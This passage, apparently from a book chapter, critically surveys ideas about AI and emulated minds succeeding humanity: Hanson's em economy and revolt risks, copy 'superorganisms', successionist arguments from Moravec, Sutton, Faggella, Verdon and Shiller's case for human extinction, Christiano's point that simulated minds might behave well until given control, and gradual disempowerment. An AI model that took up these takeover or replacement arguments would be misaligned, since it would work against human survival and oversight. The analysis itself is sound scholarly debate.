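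He also thought governments would do better to tax ems and compensate the losers than to ban copying. He admitted that, if each copy counted as a person, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

Hanson argues that trillions of poor ems might leave a rich human minority alone, because most groups that could seize power never try. His example is that short people do not kill tall people, partly because they have tall friends and partly because another group, such as blond people, might be next. Ems would also depend on the same courts, banks and property laws as humans, and robbing the humans would put those at risk. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he warns against banishing ems to space, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property.

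Caplan thinks human-like ems would be much more dangerous than this, because they would live through thousands of years in one human year. He estimates that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance per human year would be around 40%, which implies about 100 generations a year. Hanson's typical em runs a thousand times faster than a human, which gives about 33 generations a year if each lasts 30 years of em time. The risk would then be about 15% per year and 81% over a decade.

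This calculation assumes that the risk never falls, though property laws that had survived a hundred generations might be sturdier than new ones. But Hanson's growth argument also implies that the em era would last only one or two calendar years before something else replaced it. Even if he is right about the ems, humans would have a peaceful retirement only for that long, and they would have little idea what came next.

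The history of farmers and foragers is not very reassuring either. In an exchange on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, one side points out that farmers did not exterminate all foragers, and the other replies that foragers survived mainly where farmers could not easily reach them or did not want the land. Ems would not want much land at first, because they would crowd into a few dense cities, but an economy that doubled every month would soon need more.

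### Copies that act as one

Hanson's argument about short and tall people depends on revolts being difficult to organise. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that copies of one mind could overcome that difficulty. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

Such a group, or superorganism, would be unusually productive. It could save an em at its most alert, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy before it tired. It could also try different kinds of training on thousands of copies, keep the best result and delete the rest. Ems who feared deletion would resist these methods. If wages were close to subsistence, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid those ems for hardware.

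The same method would produce reliable loyalty. A government could test one em exhaustively, staff its army and police with copies, and regularly replace each copy with a fresh one from the same saved state, so that no copy's values had time to change. Losing 90% of its members in a war would be a disaster for a society of individuals, but a superorganism could replace them as it built new hardware. More hopefully, Shulman also suggests that rival powers could form joint inspection teams from copies that each side trusted, and so enforce treaties that would otherwise fail. This might lead to a single world authority able to restrain the competition that Bostrom feared would strip happiness and consciousness out of emulated minds, or to permanent totalitarianism.

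In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that shared values take a lot of resources to maintain in large groups. Copies who do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind. Resetting them all to the same state would erase it. He thinks property, contracts and trade would secure most of the same gains with fewer resources. An em could agree before being copied that it would start with certain resources and that its life would end when it could no longer pay to stay alive.

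Hanson has the better argument about ordinary business, because contracts already let strangers cooperate without sharing values. Contracts are much less useful in a war or coup, when there may be no court to enforce them. Hanson's scenario also makes a conspiracy easier than it would be among humans. If 1,000 clans earn most of the wages, and members of a clan trust each other more than identical twins do, forming a majority might require only a few hundred personalities to agree.

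### Short lives and hard work

Copies that Hanson calls spurs would do most em work. An em would make a spur at the start of a working day, and the spur would end or retire by the close of that day. Many would last for a single task of about an hour. He expects ems to see the end of a spur as something they have chosen not to remember, much as a person might forget a party after drinking too much. Whether they would be right depends on what it takes for a person to survive. The economic argument requires only that some ems see it this way, because they would take more of the work and make more copies than those who did not. Selection could therefore produce a population made up mostly of ems that accept deletion, even if deletion is death.

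Investors chose the lawyer from billions of people because she was likely to agree to being copied, which weakens the argument from consent. That argument is that she agrees to each copy, and the copy, having the same mind, would have agreed too.

Hanson defends the quality of these lives. Ems would work perhaps twelve hours a day for near-subsistence wages, but they need not suffer hunger, sickness or physical pain, and they would spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds. He adds that subsistence has been the normal condition of humans and other animals. Caplan doubts that hearing this about their child's future would comfort any parent.

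Caplan also asks why employers would not torture ems to make them work. Hanson answers that pain is rare in advanced workplaces because it does not motivate skilled workers well. But free workers would resign if an employer tried it, and Caplan points out that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not resign, worked effectively in fear of execution. Hanson's better reply is that slavery would bring little profit when free ems already worked for about the cost of their hardware. That weakens the profit motive, but some people might still enslave ems out of sadism or to get secret labour. Hanson himself warned in 1994 that someone who stole a single copy could make millions more and torture them into working in hidden places. Ems would therefore need laws against such theft, and police able to detect a crime that might leave no physical evidence.

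Their political rights would be harder to settle. If every copy could vote, anyone with enough hardware could win an election by making more copies. Bostrom and Shulman warn in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that current human norms will not always suit digital minds. Hanson suggests weighting each em's vote by its speed. This would stop people from gaining votes by running many slow copies, but it would give more power to whoever could afford more computing.

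### How Hanson's expectations have changed

In presenting his early growth model, Hanson cited a median forecast that the world economy would shift around 2025 to doubling every one or two years. He said the uncertainty was large, and the date has passed without that shift.

Hanson has also been wrong so far about the pace of AI. In 2008 he thought copying the brain was the best chance of getting human-level machine intelligence within a century. *The Age of Em* assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. He explained in a talk that he assumed this because experienced AI researchers typically told him their fields had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years, which implied another two to four centuries. AI has since advanced far faster, and nobody has emulated a human brain.

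Hanson has widened his scenario in response. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him saying that the next jump in growth might come from emulations or from "more alien forms" of AI. In *AI is Acceleration*, published on Overcoming Bias, he applies the wage argument to both. He expects human wages to fall to an AI's subsistence level once AIs can replace almost all human labour, and he advises people to insure themselves against suddenly losing their jobs. Other economists now discuss very rapid growth without emulations. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, reports Korinek's warning that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years.

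Hanson has become more doubtful about the timing. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, on Overcoming Bias, he predicts that falling populations will bring a long pause in innovation after about 70 more years' worth of progress, and that neither ems nor fully human-level AI will probably arrive before then. He now hopes they will, because he believes the dominant world culture is drifting into habits that will make it decline, and that competition among digital minds could restart healthy cultural evolution. In 1994 he presented the rapid evolution of ems' values as something people would have to live with, but he now sees it as a reason to want digital minds.

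The wage argument applies to any worker that can be copied cheaply, whether or not it began as a human brain. The case for peace depends much more on ems being human, because they would start with human memories, friends and habits of obeying the law. An AI that had never been human would have only whatever ties to people its makers had managed to give it.

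## The view that artificial descendants should inherit the future

Successionists think that artificial minds could be humanity's heirs without ever having been human. Some argue that the most important things people pass on are the things they teach, and that machines can learn these too. Others think the successors could be so much happier or more capable than humans that ancestry would hardly matter.

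Among people who think artificial descendants should inherit the future, some expect succession and are content with it, some would accept it only on certain conditions, and some want to bring it about soon. These positions need separate arguments, since predicting succession is not the same as recommending it.

### Children of the mind

Moravec expected robots to match human senses and exceed human reasoning some time after 2050. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) wrote that such machines could run the companies and do the research, so that society could work increasingly well without people. Production would move into space, and the machines would subsidise Earth as a nature preserve. He wrote that "meek humans would inherit the earth" while the machines expanded into the rest of the universe.

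Hans Moravec called the machines "the children of our minds" because he thought humans had two kinds of heredity, DNA and culture. People pass on culture through example, language, books and, lately, machines. It changes much faster than DNA and already contains far more information, so he considered it by far the larger part of what humans are. A fully intelligent robot would let culture exist without a biological body, and libraries could store the information in DNA.

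The amount of information something contains is a poor test of whether it is an heir. The text of English Wikipedia takes more storage than a human genome, but nobody regards Wikipedia as a descendant. Moravec's better reason was that the robots would learn human skills, share human goals and take on human values, though this prediction could be wrong.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, held a similar view. Minsky (1994) answered the question in his title, *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, with "Yes, but they will be our children." He expected people to replace their failing organs, then add accessories to their brains, and finally replace every part of the brain, becoming machines themselves. He therefore saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them".

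Minsky's essay conflates two kinds of successor. Someone who replaces their own brain may still be the same person, so that no inheritance has taken place, whereas a mind that engineers design from scratch is someone new. Minsky was clearly thinking of new minds when he asked what they should know, how many there should be and who should decide their attributes. They might think a million times faster than humans, so that half a minute would feel like a year. He thought no popular ethical system, religious or humanist, had proved able to handle such questions.

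Minsky also presented his ideas to several audiences. At least three-quarters of the listeners seemed to feel that human lives were already long enough, while his scientist friends wanted centuries more. He found the majority's attitude worrying, but these informal polls also suggest that the people who plan for successors may want quite different things from the people who would be replaced.

### Descendants without DNA

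In July 2026 Hanson argued on Overcoming Bias that AIs are literally humanity's descendants. His post, *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, relies on a general theory of Darwinian selection in which DNA is only a special case. Under this theory, when something tends to cause similar things with the same tendency, those later things are its descendants. A novel's descendants include later novels it influenced, and a kicked pebble's descendants include other pebbles it knocks in the same direction.

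Hanson admits that the pebbles are not very valuable descendants, because they share few features with the person who kicked them and soon stop moving. So being a descendant in his sense is not enough reason to care about something. He writes that the descendants most worth supporting are those that inherit the most features, most need support, do the least harm to other descendants and are likely to spread in a wide range of circumstances. He thinks advanced AIs will do well by these criteria, since AIs already absorb nearly everything in human culture that they can.

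He adds that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He thinks people who fear future AIs are treating their descendants as rivals. One reader replied that instinct and tradition have taught people to care about biological children, and that calling AIs "descendants" will not make people feel the same way about them.

A bigger problem is that an AI that crowded out people's grandchildren would score badly on Hanson's own list, because it would harm other descendants. AIs could also be both descendants and rivals, because they would share the world with the people who made them.

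### Page's argument with Musk

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, defended succession in an argument that ended his friendship with Elon Musk. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) places the argument at a party for Musk's 44th birthday in Napa Valley in July 2015. Page described a digital utopia in which humans would merge with machines, many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources, and the best would win. Musk said that if that happened, the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future.

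The date of the argument is uncertain. *The control key* (2023), published in Time, and Fortune (2023), which draws on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, both place it at a birthday party in 2013. The date affects how closely the argument can be linked to the founding of OpenAI in late 2015.

What Page said about extinction is also uncertain. Musk testified in 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine as long as AI survived. According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, he added that OpenAI existed because Page had called him a speciesist. Musk was accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding purpose, so he had a reason to dramatize its founding. The physicist Max Tegmark gives a milder version in his book *Life 3.0*, in which Page called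 digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution.

In Page's phrase about the best intelligence winning, "best" can mean most competitive or most worth having. Whatever is best at getting resources need not be kind, happy or even conscious. Rats thrive on islands where sailors have released them, often at the expense of the native birds. Page would need some reason to think that selection pressure among digital minds would favour the qualities that make a mind worth having.

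### Sutton's case that succession is inevitable

Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, is best known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-step argument:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
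3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concluded that either AIs or humans augmented by AI will succeed present-day humans. Patel agreed with all four steps.

The third step depends partly on the first, because one reason Sutton expects research to continue is that nobody has the authority to stop it. Countries have sometimes restrained themselves without a world government, as they did when they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The limits Altman and Brockman have proposed would be an attempt to do the same with superintelligence. The fourth step depends on how large the gap in intelligence is. Power follows intelligence only loosely among humans (physicists do not rule generals, for example), but the much larger gap between humans and chimpanzees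 is nearly the whole reason humans have power over them.

Sutton also thinks people should be proud of what is coming. He divides the history of the universe into four stages, in which dust produces stars, stars produce planets, planets produce life, and life produces designed beings. Plants and animals copy themselves without understanding how they work, and human parents produce intelligent children in the same way. Designers who understood intelligence could change it deliberately, and their creations could design others. This describes a hoped-for AI better than it describes today's systems, which developers train on huge amounts of data and, as Patel pointed out, do not fully understand.

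Sutton thinks people can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring. Patel replied that kinship would not be enough, because people would be alarmed to learn that the next generation was going to be Nazi, even though Nazis were human too. He would prefer to give AIs sound values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton doubted that there were universal values to give them. He also said that most people have never had much influence over who controls atomic bombs or nation states, that humanity's record is poor, and that people should not feel entitled to the future just because they were here first.

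But he also said that any change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with succession being inevitable. If succession will happen whatever people want, their consent cannot affect whether it happens. At most, each person might choose how to take part.

Sutton compares restraints on AI to a button for switching off a child who does the wrong thing. Parents have no such button, but they control nearly everything a toddler does, and societies have police and prisons for adults. A child also cannot make a million copies of itself, as an AI might. *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore's summary of a Wall Street Journal essay, quotes both this comparison and a remark that sounds more extreme. Sutton said that if humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK" for them to go. Sutton made this conditional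 judgement in public, so it differs from the secret hope in Landymore's title. Still, Sutton does not want to slow AI development. In the February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, Sutton opposed centralised control based on fear and said people should embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

### The "worthy successor"

Moravec wrote in 1991 that humanity might produce "a worthy successor". Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research business, has adopted the phrase and promotes the idea. According to an excerpt from WIRED reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, he thinks the goal of advanced AI should be an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it determine the future of life instead of humanity. He held a symposium on the idea in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, and another at the New York Academy of Sciences in September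 2025.

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes the New York event. Faggella argued that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and compared it to a flame that humanity carries. He thought humans should let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and have joys and kinds of moral value that humans cannot imagine. The audience applauded loudly. His argument works only if the AI is conscious, since otherwise replacing humanity with it would end the consciousness he wants to preserve.

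The guests disagreed about what should happen to humans. The transhumanists hoped to preserve humanity in a heavily altered form. A biologist wanted AI to work out how best to merge with humans and then to control its own evolution, and he accepted that only a select group of people would survive. A researcher from a major AI company did not mind if nobody survived. He said that because AI had been trained on human writing, the human spirit would in some sense live on. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told Carson that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

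Vox calls the view highly influential and notes that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and policy think tanks attended. Attendance is weak evidence of belief, as Carson's presence shows. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, told the Wall Street Journal that few people hold such views but those who do have great influence. Lanier's account seems closer to the evidence, though nobody has counted how many people hold these views.

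Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 and is more impatient. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, describes it as faith in the universe's drive towards ever more intelligent systems. According to Vox, he wants people to help by developing advanced AI as fast as possible, even if that harms humanity, and has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Vox also mentions a post in which Altman told Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me". The post reads more like banter than a statement of belief, especially now that Altman is proposing limits.

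### Whether to hurry

Moravec and Minsky predicted succession and were comfortable with it. Sutton accepts it and opposes most attempts to restrain it, while Page and Verdon wanted people to pursue it. Faggella's test, by contrast, gives anyone who will accept only a worthy successor a reason to wait until they can recognise one.

Speed matters less if the future is as enormous as successionists hope. Suppose a worthy civilisation would last a billion years and be equally valuable in every year. A delay of a century would lose one ten-millionth of the total. If people used that century to raise the chance of a worthy successor by one percentage point, they would gain 100,000 times as much as they lost.

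The calculation assumes that humanity would survive the wait. If other dangers gave it a 0.1% chance of destroying itself each year, the risk over the century would be nearly 10%, far more than the one percentage point gained by waiting. A successionist could therefore reasonably want to hurry if humans would be in great danger without AI or would learn little by waiting, but faith in the direction of the universe is not evidence of either.

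### Shiller's argument for human extinction

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that humans should deliberately bring their own species to an end. His argument has four premises, of which he simply assumes the first two:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they choose, including consciousness, love, creativity and joy.
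2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human defects. Evolution shaped humans to survive and not to be happy, so they age, want things they cannot have and are cruel to one another.
3. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who those generations are. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
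4. Human lives fall well short of the best possible, and the land, energy and materials that support them could support much better artificial lives.

His conclusion, the Artificial Replacement Thesis, is that once such creatures are possible, people should "engineer the extinction of the human race" so that the resources can go to these creatures.

The third premise needs the most defence, because large policies affect who meets whom and therefore who is born. Suppose a country burns cheap coal for a century. The people who suffer from the heat in 2150 would probably not have existed under another policy, so it is hard to say that the coal made them worse off. Most people think the policy would be wrong anyway. Shiller asks why, if it is wrong to choose a worse future for a small gain, it is not also right to choose a better one for a small sacrifice. The usual answer is that harming a person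 is worse than failing to help them, but neither choice makes any particular person's life better or worse. He adds that if only harms counted, almost no major policy would be permissible, since nearly all have some bad effects in the distant future.

Shiller rejects force and suicide as means of replacing humanity. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He does not say anyone should be barred from having children, and he leaves open whether replacement is a duty or only "the good and decent thing" to do.

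If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last. Starting from eight billion, there would be about eight million people after ten generations, or roughly three centuries, and fewer than 8,000 after twenty. But this would require nearly everyone to agree for hundreds of years. Suppose 1% of people refused and had three children per couple, and their descendants did the same. This group would start at 80 million, grow by half each generation, and exceed eight billion within twelve generations. Without force, Shiller's plan would probably shrink the human population for a while but not cause extinction.

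Shiller answers three objections. One is that struggle and imperfection give life depth. He replies that designers could include whatever imperfections help, and that it would be an astonishing coincidence if humans had exactly the right amount of misery. This reply is convincing if his first assumption is true.

Another objection is that medicine and genetics could improve humans instead. He replies that building good lives from scratch would probably be easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed for repair, and that humans would still need a lot of food and space.

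The last is that humans add to the world's diversity, as pandas and blue whales do. Shiller thinks artificial creatures could be far more varied, and that much of the Earth could return to its natural state if humans were gone. But he says in a footnote that a stronger thesis is about equally plausible: people should eradicate all animal life because wild animals suffer so much. Doing that would prevent the Earth from returning to its natural state.

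He also allows that a token number of humans might remain in small communities, but this concession weakens his case more than he intends. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so if the successors moved into space, as Moravec expected, they could leave the whole planet to humans and give up almost none of that light. The argument from scarce resources would then support having artificial offspring but not human extinction.

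Shiller says that his argument can also be read as a *reductio*, in which an unacceptable conclusion shows that at least one assumption is false. Anyone who rejects the conclusion should then say which assumption to give up. He considers it very reasonable to doubt that people could ever know whether an artificial mind was conscious, but warns that better science might remove that doubt. He thinks it extreme to deny that people have serious duties to future generations. Others may hold, as defenders of loyalty to humanity do, that humans have an irreplaceable value, but he finds no good account of what that value would be.

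Shiller's second assumption, that designers would choose a mind's traits one by one, now looks doubtful too. Developers instead train AI on human writing, as the researcher in New York noted with satisfaction, and that writing is full of the cruelty and prejudice Shiller wanted to leave out.

### Danaher on meaning and artificial offspring

Shiller's principle also requires that extinction do little harm to the living, but a well-known argument by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives reason to think it would harm them a great deal. Scheffler asked how people would feel if they knew that everyone else would die thirty days after they themselves died of natural causes, or that the human race had become infertile. He thought they would despair, even though their own lives would be no shorter. Someone looking for a cure for cancer, for example, would find the work less worthwhile if no one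 would be left to use it. Scheffler concluded that much of the meaning in people's lives depends on the survival of others after their deaths, which he called the collective afterlife.

Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, turns this into an argument for building successors:

1. The collective afterlife is an important source of meaning in people's present lives.
2. People have reason to pursue projects that make the sources of meaning more secure.
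3. They therefore have reason to make a collective afterlife more likely.
4. Artificial offspring would be more likely than biological offspring to provide one that sustains meaning.
5. People therefore have reason to create artificial offspring.

Danaher's argument is about the benefit to people alive now, whereas Shiller's is about the welfare of the successors. Danaher uses Scheffler's cases to defend the fourth step. He argues that people would mourn universal infertility even if they had never wanted children, so a genetic link cannot be essential. He thinks what matters is that later beings have similar values and projects, and that they carry on human science, art and moral effort. Artificial offspring could do this without tiring or falling ill, and could survive journeys to other stars before the Sun destroys the Earth. Women would also not have to bear the physical burdens of producing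 them.

Danaher reruns Scheffler's first case with a next generation made up entirely of artificial beings like Data, the android in *Star Trek*. He expects that people would feel much the same despair if they knew that a disaster would destroy these beings thirty days after they themselves died. Even if he is right, a person can grieve for two things without accepting either as a substitute for the other. A stronger test would be to ask people how they would feel about universal infertility if artificial offspring were certain to flourish.

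Danaher says that people can judge whether artificial offspring have feelings only from their behaviour, as they do with other humans. The comparison is uneven because humans also share the same kind of brain and evolutionary history. A machine might describe grief convincingly just because it had learned to imitate human writing.

He claims less than many successionists do. He offers one reason to create artificial offspring, but accepts that dangers such as hostile AI or worse inequality might outweigh it, and he would let biological reproduction continue alongside. He also insists that the offspring's abilities be within or only slightly beyond the human range, because otherwise they might stop caring about human projects. That rules out the superintelligence that Sutton expects and Faggella wants.

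### Conditions for a good successor

The blogger Scott Alexander could imagine taking either side in the dispute between Page and Musk. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he describes one future in which robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics, make art that humans could not understand and remember humanity fondly. In another, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, leaving no conscious beings and no record of humanity.

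Alexander thinks a good successor would have to be conscious, and he worries that only a small fraction of useful ways of processing information may produce consciousness. He would also prefer many distinct individuals to something like a hive mind, and he hopes for art, philosophy and curiosity. An AI built only to make paperclips would still study physics to make better ones, but it would have no such use for music, and strict optimisation for a single goal might remove music.

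Alexander does not expect merging with AI to solve the problem. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects any similar period for AI to be over before anyone can merge with it.

His remaining condition is that the successors must not take over by force. If conscious, cultured and more advanced aliens came to kill everyone for the Earth's resources, he thinks even Page would want humans to win. He adds that it would be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He would be most willing to give up the future to an AI that respected people's rights to life, liberty and property.

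The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano set a different test in 2018 by asking which AIs would be good successors even if nobody had managed to make them do what humans want. An AI might deserve kind treatment without being a good successor. Christiano thought that its preferences would matter far more than its experiences, because they would shape everything that came afterwards. For example, a conscious AI that loved covering planets with identical warehouses would be happy, but it would create a future consisting mostly of warehouses.

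To show that a good successor was possible, he imagined a computer simulation of Earth that ran until evolution produced a civilisation slightly less mature than ours. Humans would then show its members the real world and hand over control. He did not think this was a plausible way to build AI, but the civilisation's members would have families, histories and arguments, and many people would prefer them to an empty universe.

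Humans could first watch the simulated people to see whether they were "nice". He meant that, in the same position, they would give control to a civilisation they had simulated rather than risk extinction. This is a version of the golden rule. A nice civilisation would hand over control only to another nice one, so humans would have to predict how it would judge another civilisation. The simulated people might also work out that they were in a simulation and behave well until they had control, when it would be too late for humans to correct the mistake.

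## The view that humans could lose their place without anyone deciding it

Christiano's test assumes that people would examine a possible successor and then decide whether to give it control. Humans might instead lose control without anyone deciding it, through a long series of choices that each looked sensible at the time. This slow loss could be as complete as a sudden one.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) made an early version of this argument. He argued against what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution has carried life towards more knowledge and consciousness and will probably continue in good directions. He thought the past was weak evidence for this, because observers exist only where evolution went well. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, observers on the rest would still look back on a long history of progress. He also argued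 that even a dependable trend could lead to a bad outcome, and described two futures in which life keeps getting more complex while everything people value disappears.

### Competition among copied minds

Both of Bostrom's scenarios begin with emulated minds that can copy themselves. In the first, the "Mindless Outsourcers", engineers learn to isolate parts of a mind, such as its ability to do arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard work together better and earn more. A busy mind might rent an arithmetic module when it needs to do its accounts. Later it might rent a language module, and finally one that reads its goals and makes its personal decisions. More efficient minds would outcompete those that preferred to keep these abilities.

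The modules need not be conscious, so the result could be a civilisation far more intricate than ours that contained nobody whose welfare mattered. Bostrom calls this an uninhabited society. He would not object to conscious machines replacing biological humans, since he thinks a conscious mind on silicon matters as much as one made of neurons. He compares the unconscious modules to corporations, which people value only for what they do for human beings and close down without regret.

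This would not happen if the most efficient bundle of abilities turned out to be roughly a human mind, which might be the case if modules had to fit each other so closely that standard parts would not work. Bostrom accepts that this is possible but sees no strong reason to count on it, because human minds evolved under the constraints of neurons, which cannot be copied at will or linked to another brain at high speed.

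In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", minds stay conscious but competition rewards those that give up humour, love, games, art and friendship. The most successful worker might do nothing but repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Bostrom argues that evolution could take away the love of dancing and jokes that it gave people, because humans now live far from an evolutionary equilibrium. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and few men do. Because people want few children and children take years to grow up, economies have been able to grow faster than populations, raising average incomes. Emulated minds could double their numbers in days. Even if they spread in all directions at the speed of light, the rate at which they gained resources would grow only with the square of time, while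 their population could grow exponentially. Income per mind would fall towards subsistence, as in Hanson's em economy, and minds that spent anything on leisure would fall behind.

Bostrom doubts that play and poetry would still survive as advertisements, the way a peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to carry it. Much display exists to attract mates, which minds that reproduce by copying don't need. An auditor could also inspect a mind's abilities directly, just as lenders today trust bank statements more than expensive watches. The displays that did survive might be worthless in themselves, like the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

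### Losing share without losing wealth

A group can be outcompeted and still get richer. Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for minds that are conscious and still care about things like friendship and play. Suppose that single-minded workers start with 1% of the world's wealth and increase it by 3% a year, while eudaemonic agents own the other 99% and increase it by 2%. After t years the workers' share is

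0.01 × 1.03ᵗ / (0.01 × 1.03ᵗ + 0.99 × 1.02ᵗ).

The workers' share of wealth reaches half after about 470 years and 99% after about 940. By then the eudaemonic agents would be more than a hundred million times richer than at the start, if there were still things left to own. If the workers' wealth doubled every month, as in *The Age of Em*, and the ratio of the two growth rates stayed the same, the whole shift would take about 40 months.

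Bostrom would call this a disaster even if the eudaemonic agents kept everything they owned, because nearly all the space, sunlight and matter within reach would go to purposes with no value. Someone who cares only about how well existing people live might disagree, but would still have to worry about property rights, since a minority with 1% of the wealth keeps it only as long as the majority respects the law.

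### Why Bostrom thought only the whole world could stop it

One remedy would be to prevent single-minded competitors from appearing. Error-correcting codes could stop copying mistakes, but minds also change as they learn and as they combine their parts. Some people alive today would happily give up leisure for more copies of themselves. A society would have to ban almost all personal experimentation to rule out every such change.

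Bostrom prefers to change economic incentives. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that remained conscious and kept their leisure. He doubts that a free market alone would protect such minds, partly because powerful competitors might rob them or lobby for unfair laws, and partly because their own values might drift. There is also a free-rider problem. A million people might all want joyful minds to exist in the distant future, but each would see that their own contribution made almost no difference and spend the money on something else.

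A tax in one country would not be enough either. That country would grow more slowly than its rivals, and the same selection pressure would operate between countries. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforced.

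The word "only" seems too strong. Countries with long holidays have existed beside harder-working ones for generations, and a slower-growing country can last a long time if it is easy to defend. Bostrom could reply that he is concerned with the long run, which might come soon among minds that double their numbers in days. He does not claim that either scenario is the default, and he warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

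### Why institutions have served people

Bostrom's scenarios require copied brains, which nobody yet has. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that ordinary AI could have a similar effect if it kept improving in small steps. They observe that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because none of these systems has been able to run without human work and thought. People have never seen what happens when that dependence ends.

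Companies need workers and have to pay them, and the workers spend their wages, so other companies compete to make things people want. If machines did the work, wages would shrink, and so would the share of spending from human customers. More of the economy could then go into supplying businesses with chips, power and land for their machines. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet their basic needs. The first could turn into the second if automated businesses outbid people for land and energy.

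States have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, which has given the public some leverage. In February 1917, soldiers in Petrograd mutinied rather than keep firing on crowds, and the tsar abdicated within days. A ruler with automated forces would not face that danger. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear to rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources and so depend less on their citizens' taxes and consent. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies might resemble these states.

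Norway is a partial counterexample. It found large amounts of oil in 1969 and stayed democratic, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong. Other countries might protect their citizens by strengthening their institutions before automation goes much further. But Norway still needs its citizens as nurses, soldiers and civil servants, so its example doesn't show how a state would treat citizens it didn't need.

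Culture has depended on people too, because beliefs and customs could survive only in human minds and in the things humans made and read. Customs that harmed their followers tended to lose them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, have almost disappeared. If machines write much of what people read, and read and repeat each other's work, ideas could keep spreading even if they harmed every human who held them.

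Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another. A rich automated company could lobby for laws that let it automate more, and people who had grown up confiding in machines might see little reason to object. Governments could replace lost wages with payments to everyone, but people would then rely on the state's willingness to pay while it was ceasing to need them.

80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* points out that humans could be disempowered, or even die out, even if developers prevented AI from seeking power. People would no longer be able to resist by withholding their labour or refusing orders as soldiers, so they would be as helpless as if machines had seized control. They would have had much longer to object, but there might never have been a day when objecting seemed urgent. Ezra Klein considers this kind of loss the most likely danger, according to Fakti.bg's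 *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати*, a Bulgarian report on his New York Times column. He describes it as a bargain in which people get cheap energy, new medicines and entertainment, and give up their leading role in production, science and government.

### How much protection comes from being needed

Being needed has often given people little protection. Plantation owners needed slaves and treated them brutally. Many pensioners live well while doing little paid work, but they have votes, savings and working relatives, and their society still runs on human labour. If nobody worked, people would need some other protection. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that one would appear by itself, though they do not show that people could never build one.

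*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption, which it finds in work by Kulveit and colleagues and by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, that AI would keep progressing without interruption while humans lost influence. Chip factories and power grids still depend on skilled people and stable governments. If millions of people could not afford food, the resulting disorder might halt AI development and give humans back some of their leverage. This is a good objection to the idea that absolute disempowerment could come early, while machines still need human technicians. It is weaker against relative disempowerment, because people who are growing richer have little reason to riot.

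### The dispute over handover in 2026

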